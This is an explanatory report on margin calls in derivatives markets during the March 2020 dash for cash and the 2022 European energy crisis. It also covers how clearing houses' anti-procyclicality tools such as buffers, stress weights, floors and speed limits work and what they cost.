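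Dutch pension funds and insurers hold very long interest-rate swaps, which lose value when long-term rates rise. *Interconnectedness of derivatives markets and money market funds through insurance corporations* (Fache Rousová, Ghio and colleagues, 2020) estimates that euro area insurers and pension funds had to pay almost €50 billion in variation margin between 11 and 23 March. Dutch firms accounted for more than 90% of it. Their payments equalled about 77% of their bank deposits and money market fund holdings at the end of 2019.

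The money they moved into and out of money market funds had an 82% correlation with their margin payments. Fache Rousová and colleagues calculated that the payments could explain over a third of the €40 billion that investors withdrew from euro-denominated money market funds during the turmoil. Ghio, Rousová and colleagues later examined daily flows at individual funds and also found that margin payments helped drive the withdrawals.

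The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM (2022), had more direct evidence of causation than a correlation. It studied five asset managers that had to pay €29 billion in margin within seven days. They raised the money mainly by selling short-term debt, withdrawing from money market funds and borrowing through repos. They reached the limits of the cash they could raise from their portfolios, and the AFM judged that they had a significant effect on money markets.

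However, Dutch firms had received variation margin in late February and early March, when rates were falling, and had put part of it into the same funds. The mid-March withdrawals partly reversed those deposits, so the gross figure overstates the strain on the funds.

A European Central Bank study of euro area investment funds (ECB 2020) found that daily variation margin calls on them rose from about €2 billion in early February to over €10 billion in the week of 16 March. The funds met the calls, but some probably did so by selling assets, borrowing through repos and drawing on credit lines, which amplified the market moves. The study inferred this from the funds' cash holdings and did not trace individual sales.

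### Hedge funds and US Treasuries

The argument over hedge funds concerns a strategy called the basis trade. A fund buys a Treasury bond and sells a futures contract on the same bond at a slightly higher price. The two prices converge when the contract expires, so a fund that can wait until then is almost certain to profit. Because the profit is tiny, funds buy the bonds mostly with borrowed money. Lenders typically ask a borrower to put up only about 2% of a Treasury's value, which in principle allows a fund to hold bonds worth 50 times its own money.

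The trade is risky while the fund waits, because if the futures price rises, the fund has to pay variation margin in cash. Its bond usually gains value too, and the fund can borrow more against it. But in March 2020 futures prices rose faster than bond prices, so the gain on the bond did not cover the payment. Initial margin rose at the same time. According to The DESK's *Office of Financial Research*, a news report on a US government study, margins on medium-term Treasury futures rose by more than 30% between 28 February and 16 March, and margins on long-term Treasury futures more than doubled.

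Hedge funds then sold, closing almost $90 billion of basis trades in March, according to a Financial Stability Board estimate. A Council on Foreign Relations blog post estimated that leveraged funds' futures positions fell by roughly $200 billion over March and April, and said margin calls had probably sped up the fall. By 2 April, BIS's *Leverage and margin spirals in fixed income markets during the Covid-19 crisis* (2020) had described the episode as forced selling.

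Barth and Kahn (2020) were more sceptical in *Basis Trades and Treasury Market Illiquidity*, the US government study that The DESK reported on. They agreed that funds had lost money and closed positions, but doubted that the basis trade had made the turmoil worse. If the funds' sales had disrupted the market, the Treasuries most closely tied to the trade should have fallen in price the most, but those Treasuries became more valuable during March. However, Barth and Kahn lacked precise data on hedge funds' balance sheets.

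*LTCM Redux?* (Kruttli, Monin and colleagues, 2024) uses better data, from confidential reports that large hedge funds file with US regulators. Before the crisis, these funds owned about $1.4 trillion of Treasuries and had shorted another $0.9 trillion. In March the average fund cut both positions by around 25% and ended the month with 20% more cash. Funds that sold more earned worse returns afterwards, so skilled trading probably doesn't explain the sales.

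The hedge funds' own value-at-risk limits seem to have mattered more than pressure from lenders or investors. Repo lending to the average fund hardly changed, and investors withdrew little money. The funds' risk models had put the chance of losing more than 4.7% in a month at 5%, but the funds lost 10% on average in March. Those that were already close to their limits before the crisis cut their positions more. Among the large funds, those with one standard deviation less room for risk sold 12% more. Fear of future withdrawals also played a part. Basis traders had the added problem of posting far more margin than other hedge funds that traded Treasuries.

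Most of these funds probably sold because of their own risk models rather than a clearing house's.

The same shock did not make hedge funds sell in every market. The Bank of England's *The role of non-bank financial intermediaries in the ‘dash for cash’* reported that they were net buyers of gilts during the dash for cash, although they had sold in early March.

### The missing evidence on initial margin

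The British and Dutch evidence concerns variation margin, which depends on price moves and would have been the same under any risk model. The British calls also came mostly from currency trades outside CCPs. Czech and colleagues therefore make a good case that margin calls can force sales, but say little about whether CCPs' initial margin models made things worse.

The evidence for that claim is mostly circumstantial. The Financial Stability Board noted that most of the increase in initial margin came just before and during the first days of the dash for cash, and concluded that it probably contributed to the demand for cash. But the bad news that raised volatility also made people want cash, so margin and the demand for cash would have risen at about the same time even if one had not contributed to the other.

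Firms can usually post bonds as initial margin, but the share they posted in cash rose from about 37% to 43%. This could mean that margin calls took cash out of the market when it was most needed, although CCPs may lend part of it back. It could also mean that many firms had cash to spare, which would fit with their depositing $115 billion more than required.

A study like the British one could settle the question by matching each firm's initial margin calls with its trades on the same day. In 2020 regulators lacked much of the data for this, especially on firms other than banks.

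## Margin calls in the 2022 energy crisis

Two years after the dash for cash, European gas and electricity companies faced margin calls so large that several of them asked their governments for money. They used futures mainly to protect against falling prices. When prices rose instead, the futures lost value and the companies had to post more collateral.

### Why a rising price drains a producer that hedges

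A power company can fix the price it will receive for next year's electricity by selling futures now. If the price later rises, the company loses money on the futures but earns that much more on the electricity, and the reverse happens if the price falls, so its income is the same either way. However, it must pay losses on the futures in cash within about a day, while it earns nothing on the electricity until delivery.

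Suppose a company expects to generate 100,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) and sells futures on all of it at €100 per MWh. The clearing house asks for initial margin of 10% of the contracts' value. The price then triples, and the clearing house raises the rate to 50%. The rate on German power futures rose similarly, from about 10% in early 2021 to close to 50% at its peak in 2022, according to *Margins and liquidity in European energy markets in 2022* (Avalos, Huang and Tracol, 2023), a study by economists at the Bank for International Settlements.

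| | Price at €100 | Price at €300 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the electricity on delivery | €10 million | €30 million |
| Variation margin paid | none | €20 million |
| Initial margin on deposit | €1 million | €15 million |
| Cash tied up until delivery | €1 million | €35 million |
| Income once everything settles | €10 million | €10 million |

The company is no poorer than before. Its electricity is worth €20 million more, which offsets the variation margin, and it will get the initial margin back. But it has to find another €34 million, more than three times the income that the hedge was meant to secure, and it may have to do without that money for months.

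Borrowing against future electricity or fuel is not easy. At a workshop regulators held for BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Margin dynamics in centrally cleared commodities markets in 2022* (2023), one commodity firm complained that brokers were rarely willing to convert physical assets into cash for margin.

The hedge can also turn into a real loss if the company cannot produce. A generator that runs out of gas must still deliver electricity at the agreed price, so it has to buy that electricity at the current market price. Some European generators faced this in 2022, when their Russian pipeline gas stopped arriving.

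### From the invasion to the August peak

The benchmark price for European gas comes from the Title Transfer Facility (TTF), a Dutch trading hub. In 2019 and 2020 it was usually between €3.5 and €23 per MWh, according to Avalos and colleagues. It began to climb in mid-2021 as the economy recovered from the pandemic. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it jumped to €227 on 7 March, according to the European Central Bank study *Financial stability risks from energy derivatives markets* (Furtuna, Grassi and colleagues, 2022). Prices fell back in the spring. Then Russia cut its deliveries while European countries were trying to fill their gas stores for the winter, and the price reached €339 in late August. German wholesale power, which had cost about €50 at the end of 2020, rose above €600. By the end of 2022 both had returned to pre-war levels.

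Two exchanges handle most TTF futures: ICE Endex in the Netherlands and the European Energy Exchange (EEX) in Germany. Each uses its own clearing house with its own margin model. Both required initial margin of about €5 per MWh in early 2021, and the requirement later peaked at €79 at ICE and €145 at EEX. As a share of the contract's value, initial margin rose from around 20% in November 2021 to 40% in February 2022, and to 70% at ICE in March, according to *EU energy derivatives markets* (Bouveret, Di Nello and colleagues, 2023), a paper by staff at ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator.

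Avalos and colleagues estimate that daily variation margin calls on TTF gas futures averaged €24 million before 2021 and €392 million in the first half of 2022. They peaked at €3.4 billion. Calls on German power futures averaged more than €1 billion a day after the invasion of Ukraine and reached €9 billion. Initial margin calls peaked at €1.3 billion a day for gas and almost €6 billion for power. All these amounts are rough because they are estimated from the futures closest to delivery.

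Many energy companies paid more margin than the clearing houses required, because clearing members can multiply a client's initial margin if they doubt its credit. These multipliers reached 1.5 to 2 in March 2022, according to the Financial Stability Board's *The Financial Stability Aspects of Commodities Markets* (2023). With a margin rate of 50% and a multiplier of 2, a company has to deposit the full value of the contract. One firm at a regulators' workshop had its initial margin rise 16-fold because of German power futures. Participants said that multipliers sometimes changed with little notice and no explanation.

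The total collateral is harder to estimate. *Clearing Commodity Markets and Financial Stability* (Wendt, 2023) gives the largest margin increases at the EU and UK clearing houses that handle commodities. Margin rose by 10%, or €18 billion, on the day of the invasion, and by 11%, or €29 billion, at the August peak. Those percentages imply that the clearing houses held about €180 billion in margin just before the first increase and about €260 billion just before the second. Some of that may be margin on other products they clear.

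### The €1.5 trillion estimate

The best-known figure of the crisis was far larger and came from Helge Haugane, head of gas and power at the Norwegian energy company Equinor. On 6 September 2022 he said that margin calls in Europe outside Britain probably came to more than €1.5 trillion, as Rashad (2022) reported in *Wide demand reduction only feasible solution to Europe energy crisis*. Bloomberg's *Energy Trade Risks Collapsing Over Margin Calls of $1.5 Trillion* gave the same estimate in dollars, which were then worth about as much as euros. Haugane told Bloomberg that the figure covered derivatives, not physical trade, and called it "conservative". Neither article explains how Equinor arrived at it.

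Haugane spoke of capital tied up in margin calls, which suggests collateral held at one time. If so, Equinor's estimate is very hard to believe. Based on Wendt's figures, the total was roughly €290 billion after the August increase, about a fifth of Equinor's estimate, even though it includes British clearing houses. Collateral on uncleared trades would add to this, but not by over a trillion euros, since exchange-traded contracts made up almost three quarters of the euro area market by face value and uncleared ones generally require less margin.

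Equinor may have added up daily calls over many months, which would count the same cash several times as prices rose and fell. Its figure may instead have referred to something closer to the face value of the contracts. In February 2023, after prices had dropped, EU firms' energy derivatives had a face value of about €1.1 trillion, including oil and coal. Whatever the explanation, the figure should not be used as a measure of the collateral firms had to post.

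### How companies found the cash, or avoided needing it

Energy companies turned first to their banks. Euro area banks' credit lines to power producers rose from about €3 billion to more than €6 billion between March and April 2022. Furtuna and colleagues trace most of the growth in energy firms' bank credit to Germany, where the government guaranteed many of the lines. Some commodity traders accepted high interest rates and strict conditions, and a few cut their dividends. Others got money from their parent companies. Equinor, for example, put €3.5 billion into its trading company, Danske Commodities, in December 2022 (SweetCrudeReports, *Equinor injects $3.7 billion into its energy trading business*, 2022).

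Wendt notes that some banks stopped extending credit to smaller or weaker companies, mainly to control their exposures and meet regulatory requirements. As clearing members, the banks were already exposed to these companies because they had to pay the clearing house if a client did not. At the end of August, four banks cleared about 85% of exchange-traded energy positions.

A producer that has sold futures closes its hedge by buying them back. This is the forced-selling loop in reverse, because the purchases push the price up and everyone else who has sold futures faces new margin calls. One speaker at the regulators' workshop said that smaller firms had in some cases made price swings worse by unwinding positions instead of meeting higher initial margin.

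The clearest example comes from the nickel market, where the price on the London Metal Exchange rose by more than 270% in three trading days in March 2022. Exchange members posted nearly $16 billion of margin between 4 and 7 March. Some firms that had bet on or hedged against a lower price bought contracts to close their positions, which drove the price higher. The exchange suspended trading and cancelled some trades.

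Avalos and colleagues estimated how initial margin affected open interest, the total quantity of futures outstanding, in energy markets. They used weekly data from 2021 and 2022 on prices, volatility, margin and open interest in a vector autoregression, a statistical model in which each variable depends on the recent past of all the variables. When initial margin rose by 13 percentage points of contract value, open interest in TTF gas futures fell by about 17% within three weeks and took about ten weeks to begin recovering. In German power futures, it fell by 39% within a week but recovered within a month.

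These results are consistent with forced selling of positions (or, for producers, forced buying), but two years of weekly wartime data cannot prove it. Firms may have wanted smaller positions for reasons the model does not capture, and some of the missing contracts had moved off the exchanges.

In a letter of September 2022, summarised in Macchi di Cellere Gangemi's *Energy news do authorities take price volatility on energy seriously*, ESMA warned that cash strains were forcing non-financial firms to cut positions or leaving them poorly hedged. But a study of August 2022 that ESMA (2023) published a year later found that firms had met their margin calls on time and had not reduced their positions. Both accounts may be right. Open interest fell most clearly in early 2022, when the shock was sudden. By August, companies had had months to arrange credit, and the weakest may already have cut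 back.

The large firms would have struggled to close their positions at the same time. Bouveret and colleagues calculate that in late 2022, the five non-financial companies that had sold the most of EEX's busiest power future held positions equal to more than five days of the whole market's trading. On Nasdaq's Nordic power exchange, the equivalent figure was more than 16 days.

Firms that kept hedging often hedged less effectively. Before the war, some could fix prices two or three years ahead, but trading in contracts longer than about 18 months largely stopped. More firms resorted to "dirty" hedges, using an actively traded short-term contract such as TTF gas to cover a different product or a later date. The price of that contract may not move in line with the price the firm needs to hedge.

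**Moving to uncleared trades.** Companies with good credit could keep their hedge and avoid most of the margin. One method, known as an exchange of futures for swaps, works like this:

1. The company hands its futures position to a bank and receives a private contract, a swap, that gives it the same protection.
2. The bank posts the initial and variation margin to the clearing house.
3. The company pays the bank a fee. It posts no initial margin, and pays variation margin only if its losses pass an agreed threshold.

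If the power company in the example had made such a trade at the start, with a threshold of €25 million, it would have posted no collateral when the price tripled. The bank would have had to provide the cash instead, and would have lost up to €20 million if the company had then failed. Two energy firms can also close opposite futures positions and replace them with a private contract for physical delivery.

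The uncleared share of non-financial firms' natural gas positions rose from less than 15% in early 2022 to more than 30% a year later, and for power it rose from 20% to over 50%. These figures probably overstate the shift away from clearing, because uncleared contracts run for longer. As prices fell, firms replaced expiring futures at lower values, while old swaps stayed on the books at high ones. Data up to October 2022 showed only a minor shift across the whole market, although some contracts for physical delivery are exempt from the reporting rules. Banks also limit how much credit they give any one company, and smaller firms with weak ratings found it hard to leave the exchanges.

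Other firms continued to clear their trades but moved them to a different exchange. A gas-fired generator buys gas futures and sells power futures, so when energy prices rise it gains on the gas futures and loses on the power futures. The gains reduce its margin only if both contracts are held at the same clearing house. EEX already dominated power trading, which gave firms a reason to move their gas contracts there. Over 2022, open interest in TTF futures roughly halved at ICE, from 1.3 billion to 0.7 billion MWh, and rose by about the same amount at EEX.

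### Emergency support

By early September several governments had decided that the banks could not cope alone. Finland warned of a "Lehman Brothers" moment in the power industry, referring to the US investment bank whose failure in 2008 set off a global panic.

| Government | Support offered |
|---|---|
| Germany | €7 billion loan scheme, and €19 billion for the gas company Uniper |
| Sweden | guarantees of SEK 250 billion (€23 billion) |
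| Denmark | guarantees of DKK 100 billion (€13 billion) |
| Finland | guarantees of €10 billion |
| United Kingdom | £40 billion (€47 billion) scheme to guarantee bank loans |
| Switzerland | €3.8 billion credit line for the power company Axpo |
| Austria | €2 billion credit for Vienna's municipal utility |

One estimate cited by Bouveret and colleagues puts the total, including loans, guarantees and bailouts, at €194 billion, and at more than 4% of GDP in some EU countries.

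Much less is known about how much of this money companies used. The FSB found no data on the use of state facilities in the EU. Uniper drew all of an earlier €9 billion facility and asked for €4 billion more. Besides meeting margin calls, it had to replace missing Russian gas at far higher prices.

No firm used the British scheme. Avalos and colleagues suggest that its existence may have helped to calm the market, and a guarantee can do that without paying out if it makes banks willing to keep lending. But prices had already peaked before the Treasury and the Bank of England announced the scheme, so the market may have calmed without it.

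Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, backed government help for solvent energy companies but offered central bank liquidity only to banks, according to Cyprus Mail's *Europe energy crisis may deepen with looming liquidity crunch* (2022).

The EU also changed what clearing houses could accept as collateral. Utilities own power stations and fuel but usually hold few government bonds. Under temporary rules in force from 30 November 2022, non-financial clearing members could post bank guarantees not backed by assets, and all clearing members could post guarantees from public bodies. A bank guarantee lets a company use its credit with a bank instead of its cash, but the clearing house then depends on the bank to pay.

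The relief came three months after the price peak and did not apply to variation margin, which firms pay in cash. Only energy companies that were clearing members themselves could use the bank guarantees, and most energy companies instead clear as clients of a bank. Some clearing houses had meanwhile widened their own lists of accepted collateral. One began to accept bank guarantees backed by collateral, but nobody had posted any by the time of the regulators' survey. A separate section covers the lasting changes to the margin rules, which came later.

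### A narrower shock than March 2020

The extreme price moves of 2022 were mostly in energy, metals and grain, and the cash strain was mostly in Europe, whereas in 2020 almost every market moved at once. In an FSB comparison, initial margin at a group of large clearing houses rose by almost $100 billion over the year to February 2022, compared with $160 billion in the Covid turmoil. The group was smaller than the one in the global survey described in the previous section.

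The companies under pressure were also different. In March 2020, pension funds and hedge funds sold bonds to raise cash. Utilities have few such assets to sell, so they borrowed from banks, reduced their hedges and asked for state help, and their need for cash did not set off a general rush out of safe assets. Borrowing costs did rise briefly, though the war itself could explain that. The gap between three-month dollar interbank rates and expected overnight rates, a common gauge of stress between banks, went from 0.07 to about 0.4 percentage points after the invasion.

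The financial system would also have absorbed losses more easily. Lending to 27 large commodity traders equalled only 2–6% of the core capital of banks in the euro area, Britain and the United States. The five euro area banks that lent the most had an average exposure of 15%, so a trader's failure could still have hurt individual lenders.

### Price moves or margin models?

Variation margin, which does not depend on the risk model used, made up most of the margin calls. On the worst days, it was about two and a half times initial margin for gas and one and a half times for power.

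Initial margin depends on a contract's price and on the margin rate, the percentage of that price set by the model. If the price rises tenfold and its typical percentage moves stay the same, the possible loss in euros rises tenfold, and so does the margin. At its peak, the TTF price was about 18 times its level in early 2021, so at an unchanged margin rate the original initial margin of €5 per MWh would have risen to about €90. ICE's margin peaked below that, at €79. EEX's peaked at €145, so price explains about 60% of the increase there and a higher margin rate the rest. In the second half of 2022, one-year volatility was slowly falling while margins kept rising with the price, which also suggests that the August margin calls were due more to price than to the models' reaction to volatility.

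The models reacted more strongly in March, when margin rates jumped, but the rates were not obviously excessive. Annualised volatility in TTF futures reached 300%, or about 19% a day. If price changes follow a normal distribution, a two-day loss has a 1% chance of exceeding 2.326 × 19% × √2, or 62% of the contract's value, which is close to what the exchanges required. Seven of the 12 clearing houses that BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO surveyed saw price changes in 2022 larger than the worst in their stress tests.

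Some of that volatility may have come from forced buying. The trade magazine Risk.net, in *Who blew up gas prices*, suggested that short squeezes, in which sellers have to buy back at any price, may have added to the August spike, along with government purchases of gas. ESMA attributed the spike to the need to refill gas stores and found that trading conditions had held up. It is still unclear whether forced buying added to volatility in March. Trading costs in TTF futures rose then from about 0.5% to more than 2% of the price, a sign of a thin market, in which forced trades move prices most.

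The choice of model still made a difference to the firms paying margin. EEX recalculated its margin daily, so it rose and fell with the market, while ICE changed its margin less often and in larger steps. ICE's margin never exceeded €79, but at one point it was more than 80% of the contract's value, so the price must have been below €99 at the time. The highest rate therefore came after the price had fallen far below its March peak, while ICE still held collateral it had required in worse conditions. Six of the 12 surveyed clearing houses also sometimes overrode their models manually, in some cases to slow margin increases.

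If the clearing house had kept its margin rate at 10% throughout, the power company would have avoided €12 million of the €34 million. The other €22 million came from the change in price.

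## How anti-procyclicality tools work and what they cost

Anti-procyclicality tools act on initial margin, because clearing houses can do little about variation margin, which follows the price. In calm markets, most of these tools keep initial margin higher than the risk model requires, so that it needs to rise less in a crisis. The cost is that traders have to tie up extra collateral during calm periods.

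### The three options in EU law

Murphy, Vasios and Vause (2016), in *A comparative analysis of tools to limit the procyclicality of initial margin*, set out the options in Article 28 of the EU's 2013 technical standards for clearing houses. (The next section covers the rules now in force.) A clearing house had to use at least one of them:

- **Buffer.** Add at least 25% to the margin that the model produces, and let this extra amount run down temporarily when the model's margin rises significantly.
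- **Stress weight.** Give at least 25% of the weight in the calculation to data from a period of stress.
- **Floor.** Never let margin fall below the level implied by volatility over the past ten years.

In the earlier worked example, a 5% fall in price raised estimated volatility from 1% to 1.31% a day and margin by 31%. The table applies each tool to that example, with calm-time margin without any tool set at 100. It assumes a stressed volatility of 2%, a floor at 1.2%, and a firm with no spare cash.

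| | No tool | 25% buffer, fully used | 25% stress weight | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin before the fall | 100 | 125 | 125 | 120 |
| Margin after the fall | 131 | 131 | 148 | 131 |
| Rise in margin | 31% | 5% | 19% | 9% |
| Share of position sold | 24% | 5% | 16% | 9% |
| Rise if volatility had jumped to 2.5% | 150% | 100% | 90% | 108% |

Without a tool, the first forced sale moves the price by 2.4%, more than the volatility estimate of 1.31%, so margin rises again. With the buffer or the floor, the sale moves the price by less than 1%, so the loop stops at once. With the stress weight, the sale moves the price by 1.6%, just enough to raise margin slightly again.

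The cost is that margin in calm times is 20% or 25% higher. Under the buffer or the stress weight, collateral that used to support 100 contracts supports only 80. This is also part of the benefit, because the firm enters the crisis with a smaller position. But the last row shows that no tool does much against a very large shock, since margin still roughly doubles.

The buffer's result depends on when the clearing house releases it. Murphy and colleagues use a ceiling, a level of margin that counts as high for the portfolio. If *m* is the model's margin, the firm pays

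max(*m*, min(1.25 × *m*, ceiling)).

With a ceiling of 125, the example firm's margin is 131 after the shock. With a ceiling of 200, the clearing house releases none of the buffer, so margin rises from 125 to 164 and the call is 39, compared with 31 if there were no buffer. A buffer that is not released makes every call a quarter larger. With a low ceiling, however, the buffer may be used up before the worst days.

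The stress weight fails when the market becomes more volatile than it was in the period that supplied the stressed data. At a volatility of 2.5%, the untreated model requires 250, but the blend gives 0.75 × 250 + 0.25 × 200 = 238, so the clearing house holds too little. The floor does not reduce a call when margin starts above it. If volatility had been 1.2% before the fall, the firm would have faced the whole increase.

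### Tools outside the EU list

Murphy and colleagues also tried an **adaptive stress weight**, which starts near 50% when markets are very quiet and falls as volatility rises, reaching 25% at the stressed level. In the example, it cuts the rise in margin to 13% but raises calm-time margin by 35%.

Other tools limit margin during stress instead of raising it beforehand. A **speed limit** restricts how much margin can rise in a day. At 10% a day, margin in the example goes from 100 to 110, then 121, and reaches 131 on the third day. The firm gains two days to find cash, but on the first day the clearing house holds 21 less margin than the full requirement. A **cap** sets a maximum level of margin. If losses exceed it, the default fund has to cover the difference (Vause and Murphy, 2022, *The costs and benefits of reducing the cyclicality of margin models*).

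**Volatility scaling** is part of many margin models and can either speed up or slow down their response. *A closed form model-free approximation for the Initial Margin of option portfolios* (Martini and Mingone, 2023) describes filtered historical simulation as the standard approach among clearing houses. This method divides each past return by the volatility at the time and multiplies it by today's volatility. A 3% fall on a day when volatility was 2% becomes a 1.5% fall if today's volatility is 1%, and a 2% fall if volatility rises to 1.31%, so the full change in volatility passes through to margin.

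A clearing house can damp this by making its volatility estimate respond more slowly to new data. Raising the decay factor *d* to 0.99, which cut the first rise in the example to 11%, does not increase margin in calm markets. The clearing house can also adjust the scaling itself. OCC, the US options clearing house, uses a factor that enlarges the simulated moves in options' implied volatility when markets are quiet and shrinks them when markets are turbulent.

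Finally, staff can **override** the model. They might judge that a price jump was a one-off and hold margin at 115 for a week. This lets them respond to cases the formula doesn't anticipate, but clients cannot plan for a decision that depends on somebody's judgement. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO proposed in 2025 that clearing houses define in advance who may override a model and when, and review each override afterwards.

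### Coverage, cost and responsiveness

Every tool involves a trade-off among responsiveness, coverage (how reliably margin exceeds the losses after a default) and cost (the average margin over the whole cycle). A fixed margin of 100 in the example would be cheap and stable but would leave large losses uncovered in a crisis. A fixed margin of 250 would be stable and safe but would tie up two and a half times as much collateral every calm day. A margin that follows volatility is safe and fairly cheap but produces sudden margin calls.

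Glasserman and Wu (2017), in *Persistence and Procyclicality in Margin Requirements*, calculated how much extra margin is needed to keep the requirement constant. They compared a margin that follows volatility with a fixed margin that losses exceed equally often over the long run. The fixed margin has to be higher than the average of the volatility-based one, because large losses cluster in turbulent periods and the fixed margin must cover most of them.

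Their volatility model, known as GARCH, is the moving average from the worked example with a constant added, which pulls volatility back towards its long-run level:

new variance = *ω* + *α* × (return)² + *β* × old variance.

A higher *α* means that one big move raises the next day's volatility more. If *α* + *β* is close to 1, high volatility takes a long time to fade. The two numbers determine a third, *κ*, which solves

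E[(*αZ*² + *β*)^(*κ*/2)] = 1,

where *Z* is a random shock with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Over the long run, the probability of a move larger than *x* shrinks roughly in proportion to *x*^(−*κ*) when *x* is large. For the S&P 500, *κ* is 5.2, so doubling the size of an extreme move makes it about 37 times rarer. For an index of credit risk at North American companies *κ* is 2.4, and doubling the size makes the move only about five times rarer.

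Glasserman and Wu estimated the parameters from market data, mostly going back to the 1990s, and simulated long histories to find how far the fixed margin exceeds the average moving one:

| | *κ* | Extra margin at 99% | Extra margin at 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro Stoxx 50 share index | 5.4 | 17% | 24% |
| S&P 500 share index | 5.2 | 17% | 26% |
| Brent crude oil | 4.6 | 19% | 26% |
| Ten-year US interest-rate swap | 3.8 | 24% | 38% |
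| Dollar against Brazilian real | 2.6 | 45% | 69% |
| North American credit index | 2.4 | 48% | 73% |

The EU's 25% buffer is therefore about right for shares and oil and far too small for credit or the Brazilian real. The stress weight has a similar problem. To match the fixed margin at 99%, a clearing house would have to take its stressed volatility from the most extreme 6% of days for the S&P 500, but from the most extreme 3% for the credit index. The EU rule did not define which days count as stressed.

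Glasserman and Wu also objected to the wording of the floor, which refers to volatility over ten years. Multiplying average volatility by the model's usual factor gives only the average moving margin, which is too low by the percentages in the table. The floor would work if the clearing house instead used the 99th or 99.5th percentile of losses over those ten years. Two years of data would clearly not be enough, since they might not include a turbulent period.

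These results are for the extreme case in which margin never changes. Real tools are designed only to slow changes in margin, so the percentages are more useful for ranking markets than as recommended surcharges.

### How the tools performed in tests

Backtesting cannot identify an overly responsive model. *An investigation into the procyclicality of risk-based initial margin models* (Murphy, Vasios and Vause, 2014) compares five models on a position in the S&P 500 from 2009 to 2012. All five passed a standard backtest at 99%, but the ratio of highest to lowest margin was 1.7 for a moving-average model with a floor and 6.2 for a model that scaled past returns by recent volatility. The largest increase in margin within 30 days ranged from 1% to 4% of the asset's value across the models.

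Once the data included 2008, two less responsive models failed the backtest, the constant-volatility model and the plain historical simulation, which draws on two years of past returns. The volatility-scaling model passed, but its ratio of highest to lowest margin rose to 7.7. Adding a floor to the moving-average model cut that ratio from 2.8 to 2.0 but left the largest 30-day increase unchanged at 2.3%.

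Another test in the study shows why tuning the decay factor alone cannot produce the right speed of response. Volatility in a simulated market jumped from 20% to 40% and stayed there for either 20 or 100 days. A model with *d* = 0.99 hardly reacted to the short jump, which is useful if the jump is noise, but it took almost 100 days to catch up with the long one. Models with 0.93 and 0.97 caught up quickly but also responded to a lot of noise.

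In the 2016 study, the same economists, all at the Bank of England, compared five tools on a portfolio of interest-rate, credit and currency derivatives typical of trades between two large dealers. They simulated 1,000 twelve-year histories, set each tool using the first ten years and measured its performance over the last two. Since they had generated the data themselves, they knew how much margin the true risk required. They measured responsiveness by the average size of the largest tenth of 30-day increases:

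- A 25% buffer, released once margin passed the 70th percentile of its history, lowered the measure by 24 percentage points. Buffers with ceilings above any margin in the ten-year history did not lower it at all, and cost more.
- A floor at the 10th percentile of past margin lowered it by almost 10 points. Higher floors did more, at the price of excess margin in calm times.
- The stress weight worked too, but left too little margin when the stressed data came from a mild period. The adaptive version reduced that problem.
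- Speed limits helped if they were loose. The tightest one increased the average shortfall in margin by about 10%.

The buffer looked worse on real data. *A CBA of APC* (Murphy and Vause, 2021) used the daily yen–dollar exchange rate from 1984 to October 2020 and a 99.5% filtered historical simulation with a decay factor of 0.98. It measured cost as average margin, and responsiveness as both a near-worst increase in margin over 20 trading days and the ratio of near-highest to near-lowest margin. Margin averaged 2.6% of the contract's value and was more than three times that on only 43 of 8,874 days.

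The buffer raised average margin by almost 25%, because the clearing house released it on only 1% of days, and it did little to limit large calls. The floor added about 0.3% of contract value to average margin and narrowed the gap between peaks and troughs, but had only a modest effect on large calls, most of which began at ordinary levels of margin, above the floor. Raising the decay factor to 0.995 was the simplest change and the most cost-effective way to limit large calls. It reduced them by more than the floor, the buffer or either stress weight, and cost little. A cap at the 95th percentile of past margin reduced responsiveness and slightly lowered average margin, but only just passed the backtest.

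Other portfolios gave different results. For a basket of three currencies, the buffer increased the largest margin calls, which it was meant to reduce. For a position in the price difference between two kinds of crude oil, the same cap failed the backtest. A cap at the 98th percentile passed because it let margin rise in October 2008, which avoided three exceedances. The floor reduced large calls in the first half of the yen data but not in the second.

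Murphy and Vause concluded that it might be better for regulators to set a target for how responsive margin should be and let each clearing house find the cheapest way to meet it. In 2016, Murphy and colleagues had suggested one such target, that margin on a clearing house's five riskiest portfolios should never more than triple between trough and peak.

Pedro Gurrola-Perez doubts that such targets would work. He is head of research at the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry association whose members include clearing houses. In *How confident are we of margin model procyclicality measurements?*, he found that the usual measures of responsiveness are very uncertain, both on real data and in simulations. A measure built on the largest calls depends on a few episodes, so a model could meet its target for years and miss it in the next crisis. According to Finadium's *WFE paper examines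 margin model procyclicality measurements*, he prefers case-by-case expert judgement. The federation's members have an interest in fewer binding rules, but the yen and oil results support his finding that the measurements are unstable.

Gurrola-Perez had earlier tested standard models and common anti-procyclicality tools on the events of March 2020. He reported that the tools had limited success and that some could lead to underestimating risk. The limited success fits the Financial Stability Board's finding that the rules delayed the increase in margin by only a few days.

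### What clearing houses did by 2020

About half of the clearing houses in BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's global survey had no formal framework for limiting procyclicality. Many of these still used something they regarded as a tool, such as a ten-year lookback, a volatility floor or staff discretion. Most of the clearing houses surveyed had at least one tool in their models, and floors were the most common tool in most markets.

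Around 40% of the clearing houses stated how much they would let margin rise, usually over several days. The limits ranged from 25% to 80% over five days. A firm with $10 million of margin at each of two clearing houses could therefore face a call of $2.5 million at one and $8 million at the other, with neither exceeding its limit. The clearing houses did not disclose what they would do if margin rose beyond these limits.

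Banks and brokers ranked anti-procyclicality tools ninth among 13 factors behind the size of their margin calls on cleared derivatives. Market volatility ranked first. By the 2021 survey, 79% of clearing services had neither made nor considered changes to their margin methods or intraday calls since the Covid turmoil.

Clearing houses have a competitive reason to prefer responsive models. Murphy and Vause note that these models allow lower margins in long quiet periods, which attracts business. They also cite earlier work suggesting that derivatives users choose to hold enough liquid assets for most margin calls, but not for the most extreme ones. A releasable buffer in effect forces these users to save in advance for part of an extreme call.

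### The case against heavy damping

Margin that barely moves gives less protection when it is most likely to be needed. The clearest example is the Standard Initial Margin Model for uncleared trades, whose requirements barely moved in March 2020. BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's survey of banks and brokers found that the rate of exceedances rose from less than 1% in February to over 5% in March, and that the average exceedance rose from less than $5 million to more than $100 million. Some firms then had to increase margin above the model's figure. The shortfalls that qualified for this review totalled just over $400 million, which was small compared with the $130 billion of margin the model required, and no large dealer failed. If one had, its trading partners would have been more exposed than the 99% standard implies.

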